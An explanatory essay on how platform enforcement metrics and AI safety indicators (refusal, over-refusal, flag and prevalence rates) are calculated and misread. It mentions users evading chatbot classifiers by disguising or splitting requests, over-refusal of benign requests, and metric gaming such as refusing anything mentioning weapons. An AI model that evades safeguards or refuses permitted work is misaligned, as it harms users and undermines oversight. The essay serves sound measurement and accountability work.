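# What social media moderation metrics teach about reporting AI safety indicators

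## What platforms and AI developers count and publish

Social media companies remove posts, put warnings over them and close accounts under rules they write themselves. Most of the large ones also publish periodic enforcement reports, which give figures on how they apply those rules. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots have begun to publish similar figures on how often a model declines a harmful request, how often an automatic filter flags a conversation and how many accounts the company has banned. Readers use both kinds of report to judge whether a service is safe and becoming safer, but many of the figures measure something narrower, often how much work the company did.

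Enforcement reports grew out of reports on government requests. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) traces these to 2010, when Google began to publish the number of requests it received from governments to remove content or hand over information. LinkedIn, Microsoft and Twitter soon did the same, and many more companies followed after Edward Snowden disclosed the US National Security Agency's surveillance programmes in 2013. In 2015 the online marketplace Etsy added a report on breaches of its own terms of service. Facebook set the pattern for large platforms in May 2018 with its first Community Standards Enforcement Report, which covered October 2017 to March 2018.

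### How a platform moderates and what it counts

*Understanding the Facebook Community Standards Enforcement Report*, by Facebook vice-presidents Schultz and Rosen, describes the process behind that first report. Users report posts they think break the rules, and the company's own staff and software flag others. The software includes classifiers, which are models that label content as violating or not, often by comparing a score with a threshold. A trained reviewer then compares the post with the written rules. A reviewer who finds a violation records its type and removes the post, covers it with a warning or disables the account. A post that breaks no rule stays up, however many users report it. The post's author can appeal, which means asking the company to look again. Facebook's figures start in late 2017 because before that year its reviewers did not have to record which rule a post had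 broken.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, now bases the report on five figures. Its *Sharing results* lists them as prevalence, content actioned, proactive rate, appeals and restores.

Prevalence is the estimated number of views of violating content divided by the estimated number of all content views. Meta estimates both from a sample that people label by hand. It counts views because a violating post may reach nobody or a million people. For the second quarter of 2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* put the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07% to 0.08%, or seven to eight views per 10,000.

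Content actioned is the number of items the platform removed, covered with a warning or otherwise restricted. This number depends heavily on the counting rules. Facebook counts a post with four photos as five pieces of content. Removing three of the photos adds three to the count, but removing the whole post adds only one. Facebook doesn't count posts and accounts that it blocks at the moment of creation. Schultz and Rosen thought that including them would have added millions a day.

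The proactive rate is the share of the items acted on that the company found before a user reported them. In the first quarter of 2018, Facebook acted on 1.9 million pieces of propaganda from ISIS, al-Qaeda and their affiliates, and found 99.5% of them first. The appeals figure is the number of items whose removal people contested, and the restores figure is the number of items the company put back. Meta also restores items when it discovers a mistake itself, so dividing restores by appeals does not give the share of appeals that succeeded.

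Two of these figures can rise together while users are no safer. Schultz and Rosen describe an attack in which spammers post the same malicious link 10 million times. Suppose Facebook would otherwise have acted on 1 million pieces of spam that quarter and found 600,000 of them before users reported them, a proactive rate of 60%. Its software recognises the link, and the company deletes all 10 million copies before anyone complains. Content actioned rises to 11 million and the proactive rate to 96%, though detection has not improved. Users may have seen the spam a few times or many thousands of times, and prevalence is the only one of the five figures that would reflect the difference.

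### How an AI service limits harm and what it counts

Platforms mostly act on content after it has appeared, while chatbot developers mostly act before the user receives anything. Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, points out that the user may not notice. People usually find out when their post is deleted, but they may not recognise a vague or cautious answer as moderation. A chatbot's response also usually goes to one person, so the natural measure of prevalence for AI is the share of responses that break the rules.

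OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety document that accompanied a new family of models, describes several layers of protection. OpenAI first trains the model to respond safely. Classifiers check answers as the model writes them and can stop an answer midway, while other automated systems detect patterns across conversations that no single message would reveal. The company can also warn users or close their accounts.

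Developers measure the effect of training with a refusal rate, the share of requests that the model declines, and an over-refusal rate, the share of permitted requests that it declines. A high refusal rate is good on harmful prompts, bad on harmless ones, and could be either in ordinary use, so developers tend to give two numbers. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its model Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of recent models. For classifiers, developers measure a flag rate, the share of requests or responses that the classifiers mark as violating. For account enforcement, they count bans, appeals and overturned bans, which are very similar to the counts that platforms publish.

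### Test prompts and production traffic

A developer can measure any of these rates on a test set, which is a fixed collection of prompts, or in production traffic, which is the real conversations that the deployed system handles. The two results can differ enormously. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 without the classifiers and other outer safeguards, on conversations built around cases that its existing models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. Such a set helps developers compare models on difficult cases before release, but it can also favor the newer model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the lower refusal rates of two earlier models on one set of adversarial prompts were expected, because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models.

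OpenAI estimated what ordinary users would encounter with its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by taking past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, having the new model rewrite the last reply, and using software to label the results. It forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns would break its harassment policy. OpenAI also replayed conversations with the old model and compared the results with what that model had actually produced; the median gap was a factor of 1.2. This comparison tests the replay method but not the labels, which OpenAI concedes may be imprecise for rare behaviour. The sample also leaves out conversations with images and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Even so, the forecast is far closer to a prevalence figure than any score on hard prompts.

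### Precision, recall and accuracy

Any system that flags content can miss content that breaks the rules or flag content that doesn't, and a small table can show these two kinds of mistake separately. For example, a chatbot might give 100,000 responses, of which 100 break the rules, and a classifier might flag 150.

| | Breaks the rules | Allowed by the rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 80 | 70 |
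| **Not flagged** | 20 | 99,830 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that broke the rules, here 80 out of 150, or 53%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the classifier flagged, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were correct. The classifier correctly flagged 80 items and correctly left 99,830 unflagged, out of 100,000, so its accuracy is 99.91%. Accuracy is almost worthless in this example because a classifier that flagged nothing would score 99.90%. The flag rate is 0.15% and the prevalence is 0.10%, so the flag rate is a poor estimate of prevalence even when the two look close.

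A company can calculate precision by rechecking the 150 flagged responses. Recall also depends on the 20 that nobody has looked at, so the company has to sample unflagged responses too. The proactive rate, whose use critics later disputed, also leaves out violations the platform missed. It covers only items the platform acted on, so a platform that missed half of all violations could still report 99%.

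With a lower threshold, the classifier flags more content, which normally raises recall and lowers precision. Meta began publishing precision only in 2025. For the end of the first half of 2026, it reported precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one in eleven Facebook enforcement actions was a mistake.

Everything in the table depends on who decides which cases belong in each column. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had chosen a wide safety margin, so its classifiers would continue to block some benign uses. It defined false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block". Under that definition, a harmless request that Anthropic has decided to block counts as a correct block, so measured precision can be higher than it seems to the person making the request.

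### What a safety indicator is for

None of these numbers shows by itself that a system is safe enough. Engineers of self-driving vehicles have worked on the same problem, and *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) offers a strict test. It starts from the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A safety performance indicator is a measured value with a threshold, tied to one claim in that argument. The value supports the claim while it stays on the right side of the threshold. If it crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the engineers have to find out what they overlooked. For example, knowing that a camera misses 1% of pedestrians is of little use until the engineers have worked out what miss rate the rest of the vehicle can tolerate.

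The same idea applies to a deployed AI system, where a safety indicator is a number tracked over time to show whether a safety claim still holds. A developer might claim that no more than 10 in 100,000 responses break its harassment policy. A forecast of 8.6 would support the claim, and a later finding of 12 in production traffic would count against it. Content actioned can't serve as this kind of indicator, because no particular number of removals would show that a platform had become unsafe. Prevalence could, but Schultz and Rosen, who called it the number to which Facebook holds itself accountable, set no level that would count as failure. They said only that the company wanted it as low as possible.

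An indicator stops being informative when people start working to improve the number itself, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. A team that must raise its refusal rate on harmful prompts can train the model to decline anything that mentions a weapon. Schultz and Rosen note that the proactive rate can fall when user reporting improves. A team told to raise that rate therefore has a reason to neglect the button for reporting posts.

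A metric can be distorted without anyone intending it. HealthBench, a test of how well and how safely models answer health questions, can reward long answers because they have more chances to earn points. Of eight models that OpenAI compared in July 2026, GPT-5.1 had the highest raw score, 64.2, and the longest answers, averaging 4,222 characters. After OpenAI deducted points for length, GPT-5.1 came last, with 50.9. The usual defence is to publish a second metric that gets worse when someone games the first. OpenAI does this when it plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones.

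### Proposals to carry platform reporting over to AI

In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor called on generative AI companies to publish transparency reports, as social media companies do. For each category of harmful output, they wanted companies to define it, explain how they detect it, and report how often it occurred in the reporting period, how well they enforced their terms of service, and how well their safety filters worked. The reports would cover deliberate misuse, false information that users rely on, and harmful output that nobody asked for. A company could estimate frequencies from a small sample of conversations and use software to narrow down what people need to examine. They thought people would still be needed, because if software could detect every harm, the company could build the product to avoid those harms.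 Laboratory tests could not replace the reports, because much of the harm depends on how people use a model.

They complained that outsiders could not tell whether platforms enforced their policies. They cited ProPublica's reporters, who repeatedly found discriminatory advertisements on Facebook after the company claimed to have removed them. They expected the problem to be worse with chatbots, because researchers can see public posts on platforms but not users' conversations with chatbots.

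Bommasani and colleagues turned the idea into a reporting format in February 2024. They credited platform reports with gathering information in one place, structuring it clearly and, in the best cases, explaining its context. But platforms chose what to include and could leave out anything unflattering. Their different formats and measures made companies hard to compare, and they often didn't explain how they had calculated their statistics. Outsiders rarely had enough access to check the results. Bommasani and colleagues proposed that every developer of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and similar products, report the same 100 items. One item was the frequency of usage-policy violations. They warned that detected violations are only part of the total, which a company has to estimate by sampling.

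Developers have adopted parts of this unevenly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that seven companies agreed to submit reports in 2025, down from 14 the year before, and that the average score fell from 58 to 40.69 out of 100. The drop in participation is the firmer finding. Only nine of the 100 scoring items stayed the same between the two editions and some became stricter, so a harder test may explain part of the fall in scores. The 2025 index includes an item on how often a developer enforces its acceptable-use policy, and cites Meta's enforcement report as an example of such disclosure. Only Anthropic earned full marks on acceptable-use policy, and Meta, scored as the developer of the Llama 4 model, came last with 40%.

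OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes the company's classifiers, human review and appeals but gives no figures; OpenAI's forecasts of prevalence appear in its system cards. Anthropic publishes counts much like a platform's. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) listed 1.1 million banned accounts for July to December 2024, with 36,000 appeals and 1,500 bans overturned. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gave 690,000 bans for the next half-year, and the January 2026 edition gave 1.45 million for the second half of 2025. For January to June 2026, Anthropic reported 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 bans overturned. This almost eightfold rise in half a year could come from more abuse, better detection, more users or stricter enforcement, and readers cannot tell which from the number of bans alone. Anthropic also reports on some features of Claude.ai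 under the EU's Digital Services Act, and its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) uses the standard forms that the regulation prescribes.

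## Choosing a measure of how much harm is caught

A count of bans or removals leaves out whatever the company failed to find. When politicians and investors asked Facebook about hate speech, its executives often answered with the proactive rate, which is the share of removed content that the company found before users reported it. In October 2021 Rosen, in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, put this rate at over 97% for hate speech, up from 23.6% when Facebook first published it. That month newspapers reported internal estimates that Facebook was removing 5% or less of the hate speech on its platform. Both numbers could be correct, because the proactive rate doesn't count hate speech that Facebook never removed.

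### What the proactive rate leaves out

The proactive rate and recall have different denominators:

Proactive rate = violating items the company found first ÷ violating items it acted on

Recall = violating items it acted on ÷ all violating items

Suppose that users publish 10,000 posts that break the rule against hate speech, and the platform removes 400 of them. Its software found 388 of those before anyone reported them, and users reported the other 12. The proactive rate is 388 ÷ 400, or 97%. Recall, which here means the share of rule-breaking posts that were removed, is 400 ÷ 10,000, or 4%. The proactive rate would be 97% no matter how many rule-breaking posts stayed up, because it is calculated only from posts that were removed.

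The software can also be the first to find a post that thousands of people have already seen, as long as none of them has complained about it.

The proactive rate can even rise while enforcement gets worse. Suppose the platform gives its reviewers less time for complaints, and they now reach only 4 of the 12 posts that users reported. The platform removes 392 posts instead of 400, so recall falls slightly, but the proactive rate rises to 99%. Wall Street Journal reporting carried in Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform* describes a similar case at Facebook, which cut reviewers' time for hate speech complaints in 2019 and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints, inflating the apparent success of its software in the public statistics. Cost was one motive. A Bloomberg story in the Daily Maverick put the cost of reviewing hate speech reports at about $2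 million a week, though a Facebook spokesman said the overall budget for fighting hate speech held steady that year.

The proactive rate shows whether Facebook or its users found the posts that were removed. Its rise from 23.6% to 97% is good evidence that Facebook had stopped relying mainly on users to find them, but it gives no information about the posts that nobody found.

### How the figure was misread

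Small changes in wording turned the proactive rate into a much stronger claim. *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*, Kissane's 2023 essay on Facebook's part in the violence there, compares two statements Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made to Congress in April 2018. He told senators that software flagged 99% of the ISIS and al-Qaeda content "that we take down" before any person saw it. The next day he told a House committee that the software could identify and take down 99% of such content "in our system". The second statement is about recall, and the proactive rate can't support it.

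Journalists made the same mistake. Kissane quotes Ars Technica reporting in 2020 that algorithms caught about 95% of hate speech on Facebook, and Fast Company reporting that Facebook removed 95% before anyone saw it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A whistleblower's power*, a summary of Washington Post reporting, makes a third claim, that Zuckerberg testified that the company removes 94% of the hate speech it finds. Kraemer (2024), a critic of the company, wrote in *On Social Media, Transparency Reporting is Anything But Transparent* that Facebook claimed to have "proactively removed" 94.8% of hate speech. When so many careful readers misread a number, the company that publishes it should expect others to misread it too.

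According to Just Security's *SEC Complaints*, Facebook also cited its proactive rate for hate speech, among other things, to argue against a shareholder proposal before its 2021 annual meeting. Shareholders had proposed that the company evaluate its response to false and divisive information, and Facebook called the proposal unnecessary.

### The leaked estimates

Much of the evidence about recall came from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who copied tens of thousands of internal documents before leaving in May 2021. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. One accused Facebook of misleading investors by boasting about its proactive rate while its own staff estimated that it removed very little hate speech. In an interview reported in CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, Haugen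 said that Facebook "picks metrics that are in its own benefit".

In the earliest estimate, from mid-2019, a senior engineer wrote that automated systems removed posts that accounted for 2% of hate speech views. The engineer thought it would be very hard to get beyond 10 to 20% without a major change of strategy. In March 2021, another team estimated that those systems removed posts that accounted for 3 to 5% of hate speech views, and 0.6% of all content that broke the rules on violence and incitement.

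Another estimate had leaked in December 2020, when BuzzFeed News obtained a data scientist's farewell note to Facebook colleagues. The scientist estimated that about one in every 1,000 pieces of content broke the hate speech rules, or 5 million of the 5 billion pieces posted each day. The note concluded that Facebook was deleting less than 5% of those 5 million, even with its moderators and software combined.

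People on both sides of the dispute quoted these numbers as though they measured one thing. They differ in what they count and in what they divide by:

| Figure | What it counts | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Over 97% | Removed hate speech that Facebook found before a user report | All hate speech it removed |
| 3 to 5% | Views of hate speech posts that automated systems removed | All views of hate speech |
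| Under 5% | Hate speech that software or moderators deleted | All hate speech posted |
| 0.6% | Violence and incitement content that automated systems removed | All content that broke those rules |
| 0.05% | Views of hate speech | Views of all content |

The percentage of posts a platform removes can differ widely from the percentage of views those posts received. If a platform deletes one post that a million people have seen and leaves up 99 that nobody has opened, it has removed only 1% of the posts, but that 1% accounts for nearly all of the views. However, a measure that counts only the views a post received gives almost no credit for quick deletions, because a post that the software deletes within a minute has hardly any views.

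Rosen objected to the data scientist's estimate on these grounds, telling BuzzFeed News that it "incorrectly compares views and content". The objection has some force, because Facebook's prevalence figure for hate speech, then about 0.1%, was a share of views, and the scientist seems to have applied it to a count of posts. The scientist had foreseen the problem but thought it didn't change the conclusion, and a rough check supports this. Facebook reported acting on 22.1 million pieces of hate speech in one quarter of 2020. At 5 million a day, users would have posted about 460 million that quarter, so Facebook acted on 4.8% of them. If hateful posts drew more views than average posts, there were fewer of them and Facebook acted on a larger share. But for Facebook to have acted on even half, hateful posts would have needed about ten times the views of an average post.

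The leaked estimates are not independent. The SEC complaint and BuzzFeed News quote the sentence about deleting less than 5% in the same words, so both probably had the data scientist's note. Kissane reproduces a longer excerpt that also contains the 0.6% figure and mentions earlier, more rigorous estimates of about 3%. As Kissane acknowledges, Haugen's lawyers chose excerpts that contradicted Facebook's public statements, and any internal dissent is missing. The estimates are therefore weak evidence for any exact percentage, but much better evidence that Facebook was missing most hate speech, since they would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more to reverse that conclusion.

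One of the leaked documents also helps explain why recall was so low. Its writer describes the usual method, which is to pay people to label 100,000 pieces of content, train a classifier on the labels, and let it delete content automatically at 95% precision, meaning about one deletion in 20 is a mistake. Whether something is hate speech often depends on who is speaking and why, so a classifier can reach that precision only by deleting the clearest cases and leaving the rest up. The writer thought this method would never reduce hate speech much.

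### Testing Facebook's reply

Rosen conceded in October 2021 that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing", and argued that prevalence was a better measure than removals. Prevalence had fallen by almost half in three quarters, to about 0.05% of views. Facebook removed a post automatically only when its software flagged it with very high confidence, because a looser threshold would also delete posts by people describing or condemning abuse they had suffered. At lower confidence, Facebook could show the post to fewer people, stop recommending the group or page behind it, or send it to a reviewer. Andy Stone, a company spokesman, added that the leaked percentage covered only automated removals.

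Much of this is right. Prevalence is a far better measure of how often users encounter hate speech than the proactive rate or recall. It falls, as it should, when Facebook shows a hateful post to fewer people, while a count of removals doesn't change. Stone's point also holds for the Journal's figures, which were about automated systems, but not for the data scientist's estimate, which included moderators' deletions.

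But Facebook's critics had asked how much of the hate speech it caught, and prevalence doesn't measure that. The five views in 10,000 were those that remained after Facebook's efforts. If those efforts had prevented 4% of hate speech views, there would have been 5.2 per 10,000 without them. If they had prevented 90%, there would have been 50. The published prevalence would be the same in both cases, so a platform could have a low figure because it polices hate speech well or because its users don't post much of it. Prevalence also depends on how much else people view. If users viewed twice as much other content and the same amount of hate speech, prevalence would fall by almost half. Rosen credited Facebook's AI systems with a significant portion of the fall in prevalence, but didn't estimate what would have happened without them.

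A global average also hides local failures. At 0.05%, someone who views 200 posts a day would see hate speech about once every ten days on average, but actual exposure varies. In Afghanistan, where Facebook had 5 million monthly users, an internal review found that the company acted on only 0.23% of hate speech. Nearly 60% of the time it spent training its hate speech systems went to seven languages. Harm can also cluster in time. After police murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis in 2020, Facebook's analysts mapped user reports of hateful and violent posts and found that they jumped in two of the city's postal districts while staying low in most of the country. Such a jump would barely change a quarterly worldwide average.

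The argument about reduced distribution is sound in principle, but Facebook declined to give the figure that would have supported it, the percentage of hate speech it showed to fewer people. Reducing a post's reach is also milder than removing it, since the post stays available and the account behind it goes unpunished.

Facebook also kept using the rate that Rosen had played down. Within weeks of his post, a regional policy director answered a Reuters question about military propaganda in Myanmar by saying that the company had proactively detected almost 98% of the hate speech it removed there.

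### What outside reviewers asked for

Outside groups had been asking platforms for better figures since 2018, mostly to protect people whose posts were taken down. The Santa Clara Principles, which human rights organisations and academics drew up that year and expanded in 2021, call for the number of items actioned and accounts suspended, broken down by rule and country, along with the number of appeals, successful appeals and posts that the company restored unprompted. Under them, showing a post to fewer people counts as an action, so a company that followed them would have to include the reduced distribution figures that Facebook did not publish. They also call for information on how many complaints a company receives, who makes them, and how accurate its automated tools are. They do not call for prevalence or the share of violations missed, so a platform could comply fully without reporting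 either.

Twelve large companies, including Facebook, endorsed the principles. *How transparent are transparency reports?* (Urman and Makhortykh, 2023) compared 13 reports from ten companies with what the principles ask for and found that none met every requirement for the company's own enforcement. The reports were weakest on user complaints, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube gave no total. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether a proactive rate rose because the software improved or because fewer people complained.

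*Platform Transparency Reports*, by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, reviewed nine companies' reports, which mostly covered 2023. ADL asked first for the share of views that go to rule-breaking content, which YouTube calls the violative view rate and Meta calls prevalence. Four of the nine companies, TikTok, LinkedIn, Reddit and Twitch, did not publish this rate. ADL also wanted enforcement actions as a share of all content on the platform, and data that outside researchers could use to check the results. It complained of "numerators without denominators", such as the 750,000 pieces of organised hate content that Meta acted on in one quarter, which could be most of the organised hate content on the platform or a small fraction of it.

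ADL did not ask for recall directly either. The share of all content that a platform acts on can't replace it, because a platform that acts on 0.005% of everything posted might be catching all the hate speech or almost none. But dividing that share by prevalence gives a rough estimate of recall. In the check on the data scientist's figures, dividing the 0.0048% of content actioned by a prevalence of 0.1% gave 4.8%. The estimate depends on the assumption that hateful posts get about as many views as other posts. Of the nine companies in the review, only Snapchat published both the share of content actioned and the prevalence.

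### Refusals, flags and reports from AI developers

AI developers rarely publish a proactive rate, but several of their figures can be misread in the same way. A refusal rate on harmful test prompts, unlike a proactive rate, is a form of recall. The developer knows that every prompt in the set is harmful, so it can count the ones the model should have declined but didn't. But this is recall only on the test set, and people who misuse a model don't draw their requests from it.

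Suppose a model declines 99% of its test prompts, and in a month of real use it receives 10,000 harmful requests. Of these, 2,000 resemble the test prompts, and the model declines 99% of them. In the other 8,000, users have disguised the purpose or spread the request over several innocent-looking messages, and the model declines 40%. Overall, it declines 5,180 requests, or 52%, which a reader could not learn from the test result. The gap between the test rate and the real rate tends to widen over time, because developers train against the attacks they know about while users look for new ones.

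The choice of unit causes trouble here too, as it did with posts and views. If someone rephrases a request for dangerous instructions ten times and the model complies only on the tenth, the refusal rate for that conversation is 90%, but the person has the instructions. A developer worried about serious misuse would do better to count the people who got a harmful answer, or the conversations that produced one. A plain refusal rate also doesn't count harm prevented by partial answers. For example, a model may prevent harm by explaining in general terms why a poison is dangerous without saying how to make it, but that isn't a refusal. Facebook complained that critics ignored reduced distribution. A developer could fairly make a similar complaint about partial answers, provided it published how often they occurred and how safe they were.

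Flag rates are harder to interpret, because they combine three quantities:

Flag rate = prevalence × recall ÷ precision

In the earlier example, prevalence was 0.10%, recall 80%, precision 53% and the flag rate 0.15%. If violations doubled and users learned to evade the classifier, so that recall fell to 40% while precision stayed the same, the flag rate would still be 0.15%. But missed violations would rise sixfold, from 20 to 120 per 100,000 responses. A falling flag rate is just as ambiguous, since it could mean less misuse or a classifier that misses more of it.

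Counts of reports to child-protection bodies have no denominator. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports from January to June 2026 to the CyberTipline, which the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs to collect reports of child sexual exploitation. Each report may help investigators, and a sudden drop would deserve an explanation, but a rise is as hard to interpret as a rise in banned accounts. To judge whether the service has become safer for children, readers would need an estimate of how much child sexual exploitation material the company's systems miss.

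### Why private chats make the proactive rate worse

On a social network, the proactive rate at least compares two ways of finding violations, because software detects some and strangers who see public posts report others. In a conversation with a chatbot, usually only the user sees the output. Someone who asked for a phishing email or a threatening letter and got it has no reason to complain, and the person who will receive it doesn't know the conversation took place.

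When users report very few violations, the proactive rate stays close to 100% even if the classifier misses most of them. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 responses that break the rules. A classifier catches 400, and users report two others, on which the developer also acts. The proactive rate is 99.5%. If the classifier caught only 40, the rate would still be about 95%. The developer could then truthfully announce that it finds more than 95% of the violations it acts on before any user reports them, even though its classifier misses 99.6% of all violations.

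Facebook had a milder form of this problem in groups of like-minded people. Its internal research found that repeat offenders often joined groups that promoted lies and bias, where other members rarely reported them. The problem is more severe in a private chat, where the only user who could report the content is the one who wanted it.

Without these complaints, developers also lack a useful check on their classifiers. A platform can count how many of the violating posts that users reported had also been flagged by its classifier. If users reported 500 such posts and the classifier had flagged 20 of them, its recall on that group is 4%. People report what offends them and overlook much else, so the sample is biased, but the company didn't choose it, and it can reveal kinds of abuse that the classifier was never trained to find. A chatbot developer has no comparable supply of cases, so it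 has to look for missed violations itself by reviewing a sample of conversations that its classifiers didn't flag.

A user who asked for help with homework and got abuse may still report it, and so may a parent who reads a child's conversations. These reports are worth counting separately because they concern harm to the user, who has some reason to report it. They reveal little about harm that the user intends for someone else. The victim of that harm may see the fake image or fraudulent message later, on another company's service, and complain there. The AI developer will hear of it only if that company can tell which model produced the material and passes the complaint on.

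## Estimating how common violations are from a sample

A company can't check every content view or AI response for violations, so it labels a sample and estimates prevalence from it. Because violations are rare, even a low rate of labelling mistakes can distort the estimate more than random sampling error does.

### Why Meta samples views

The company has to decide what to count before it draws a sample. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) says that how often people see a violating post matters, not how long it stays up. Facebook therefore samples views, because a sample of posts would give a viral post no more weight than one that nobody saw. A post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one. The company compares this to how an air quality station measures the concentration of a pollutant in the air people breathe.

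A prevalence estimate based on a sample of views also covers all the ways enforcement can fail to stop people from seeing violating posts. It counts views before anyone detects a post, while the post waits for review, and after a reviewer wrongly clears it, as well as views of posts that nobody ever detects.

However, prevalence counts every view equally, whether the post is mildly offensive or a death threat, and whether an adult or a child sees it. It is also the same whether five people each saw one violating post or one person saw five. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the system at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. To separate those two cases, they suggest also measuring the share of daily users who saw at least one violating item.

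### Drawing and weighting the sample

Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) describes how the company calculated its figures for late 2021. Meta sampled views either at random or from separate groups (strata). At least two people labelled each item, and a third settled any disagreement. The sample covered the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, but not every part or every language. If prevalence were 0.05% in the measured 90% and ten times as high in the rest, the true overall figure would be 0.095%, nearly double the measured one. A year later, *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) called Facebook's exact methods unclear.

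A purely random sample wastes most of the labelling effort, because nearly every view in it is harmless. A company can find more violations by taking extra views of content that its software considers risky, as long as it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose the software rates 1% of views as risky, and the company labels 20,000 views from each group:

| | Share of all views | Views labelled | Violations found | Rate |
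|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rated risky** | 1% | 20,000 | 900 | 4.5% |
| **All others** | 99% | 20,000 | 1 | 0.005% |

The sample contains 901 violations in 40,000 views, or 2.3%, but this overstates the prevalence because half the sample came from a group with only 1% of the views. The company has to weight each group's rate by its share of all views, which gives (1% × 4.5%) + (99% × 0.005%), or 0.05%. The one violation in the larger group accounts for a tenth of that estimate. If reviewers had found three there, the estimate would have been 0.06%.

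Pinterest uses a finer version of this method. Each item's chance of entering the sample depends on its number of views multiplied by a risk score, and the estimate divides by that chance:

Prevalence = sum of (violating views ÷ chance of selection) ÷ sum of (all views ÷ chance of selection)

Both sums run over the items in the sample. Poor risk scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, as long as every item has some chance of selection. When Dobi and colleagues severely degraded the scores in a simulation, the average estimate moved by less than 0.3%, but its margin of error grew by 63%. In real use, the scores raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. Relying on the scores too heavily can also make the estimate less precise, because a violation with a very low score then gets a very large weight. In the simulation, raising the scores to the fourth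 power made the margin of error 2.9 times as wide as using them unchanged.

### How many views the company must label

Even with perfect labels, the estimate varies from one sample to the next. Companies usually express this variation as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains the range around the company's precision figure this way.

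For a simple random sample, the number of labelled views needed is about:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the true rate, d is the margin of error and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. For a true rate of 0.05% and a margin of plus or minus 0.01 percentage points, p is 0.0005 and d is 0.0001, so the required sample is about 192,000 views. On average, only about 96 of them would be violations. That count would typically vary by about 10 between samples, so the 95% margin is about 19 either way, or a fifth of the estimate.

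Halving the margin requires labeling four times as many views, about 768,000. Separate figures for 50 countries, each with the original margin, would require 9.6 million, which helps explain why a company might publish only a worldwide average. With the rates in the table above, a stratified sample of 40,000 labels gives about the same margin as a simple random sample of 192,000.

For very rare violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit. In the last quarter of 2021, it reported a prevalence of "at most 0.05%" for terrorist propaganda on Facebook and 0.02% to 0.03% for hate speech. Readers could tell only that terrorist propaganda was no more than about twice as common as hate speech.

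### How labelling mistakes distort the estimate

The confidence interval accounts for chance in drawing the sample, but it assumes that every label is right. Reviewers can miss violations, which lowers their recall, also called sensitivity. They can also label harmless views as violations, and the share of harmless views that they get wrong is the false-positive rate. Together these determine the measured prevalence:

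Measured prevalence = recall × true prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − true prevalence)

Suppose true prevalence is 0.05%, recall is 90% and the false-positive rate is 0.1%. In a sample of 192,000 views, reviewers correctly label 86 of the 96 violations. They also wrongly label 192 of the 191,904 harmless views. These 278 labels put measured prevalence at about 0.145%, almost three times the true figure. If better training halves the false-positive rate, the 192 mistakes fall to 96 and measured prevalence falls to about 0.095%. The company could then announce a drop of about a third even though the content has not changed.

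Missed violations affect the estimate much less than false positives do. If reviewers caught all 96 violations but still made the same 192 false positives, measured prevalence would rise only from 0.145% to 0.15%. Pinterest therefore puts most of its effort into reducing false positives, while keeping recall above a minimum.

A company that knows its reviewers' error rates can work backwards:

True prevalence = (measured prevalence − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

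This recovers the 0.05% in the example, but the result is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If the company believed that rate was 0.08% instead of 0.1%, it would calculate a prevalence of 0.072%, and if it believed the rate was 0.12%, it would calculate 0.028%. Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points takes about 96,000 harmless views with trustworthy labels. The error rates must also be the same in that test as in the sample. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) makes the similar point that estimates relying on classifiers are unbiased only if certain relationships stay stable from one dataset to another.

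Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reported that the estimated prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributed the apparent increase to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers worked, which affected how they labelled the sample. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave largely the same explanation for several increases on Facebook and Instagram. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributed a reported rise in violent content on Facebook to more accurate labelling rather than an actual increase.

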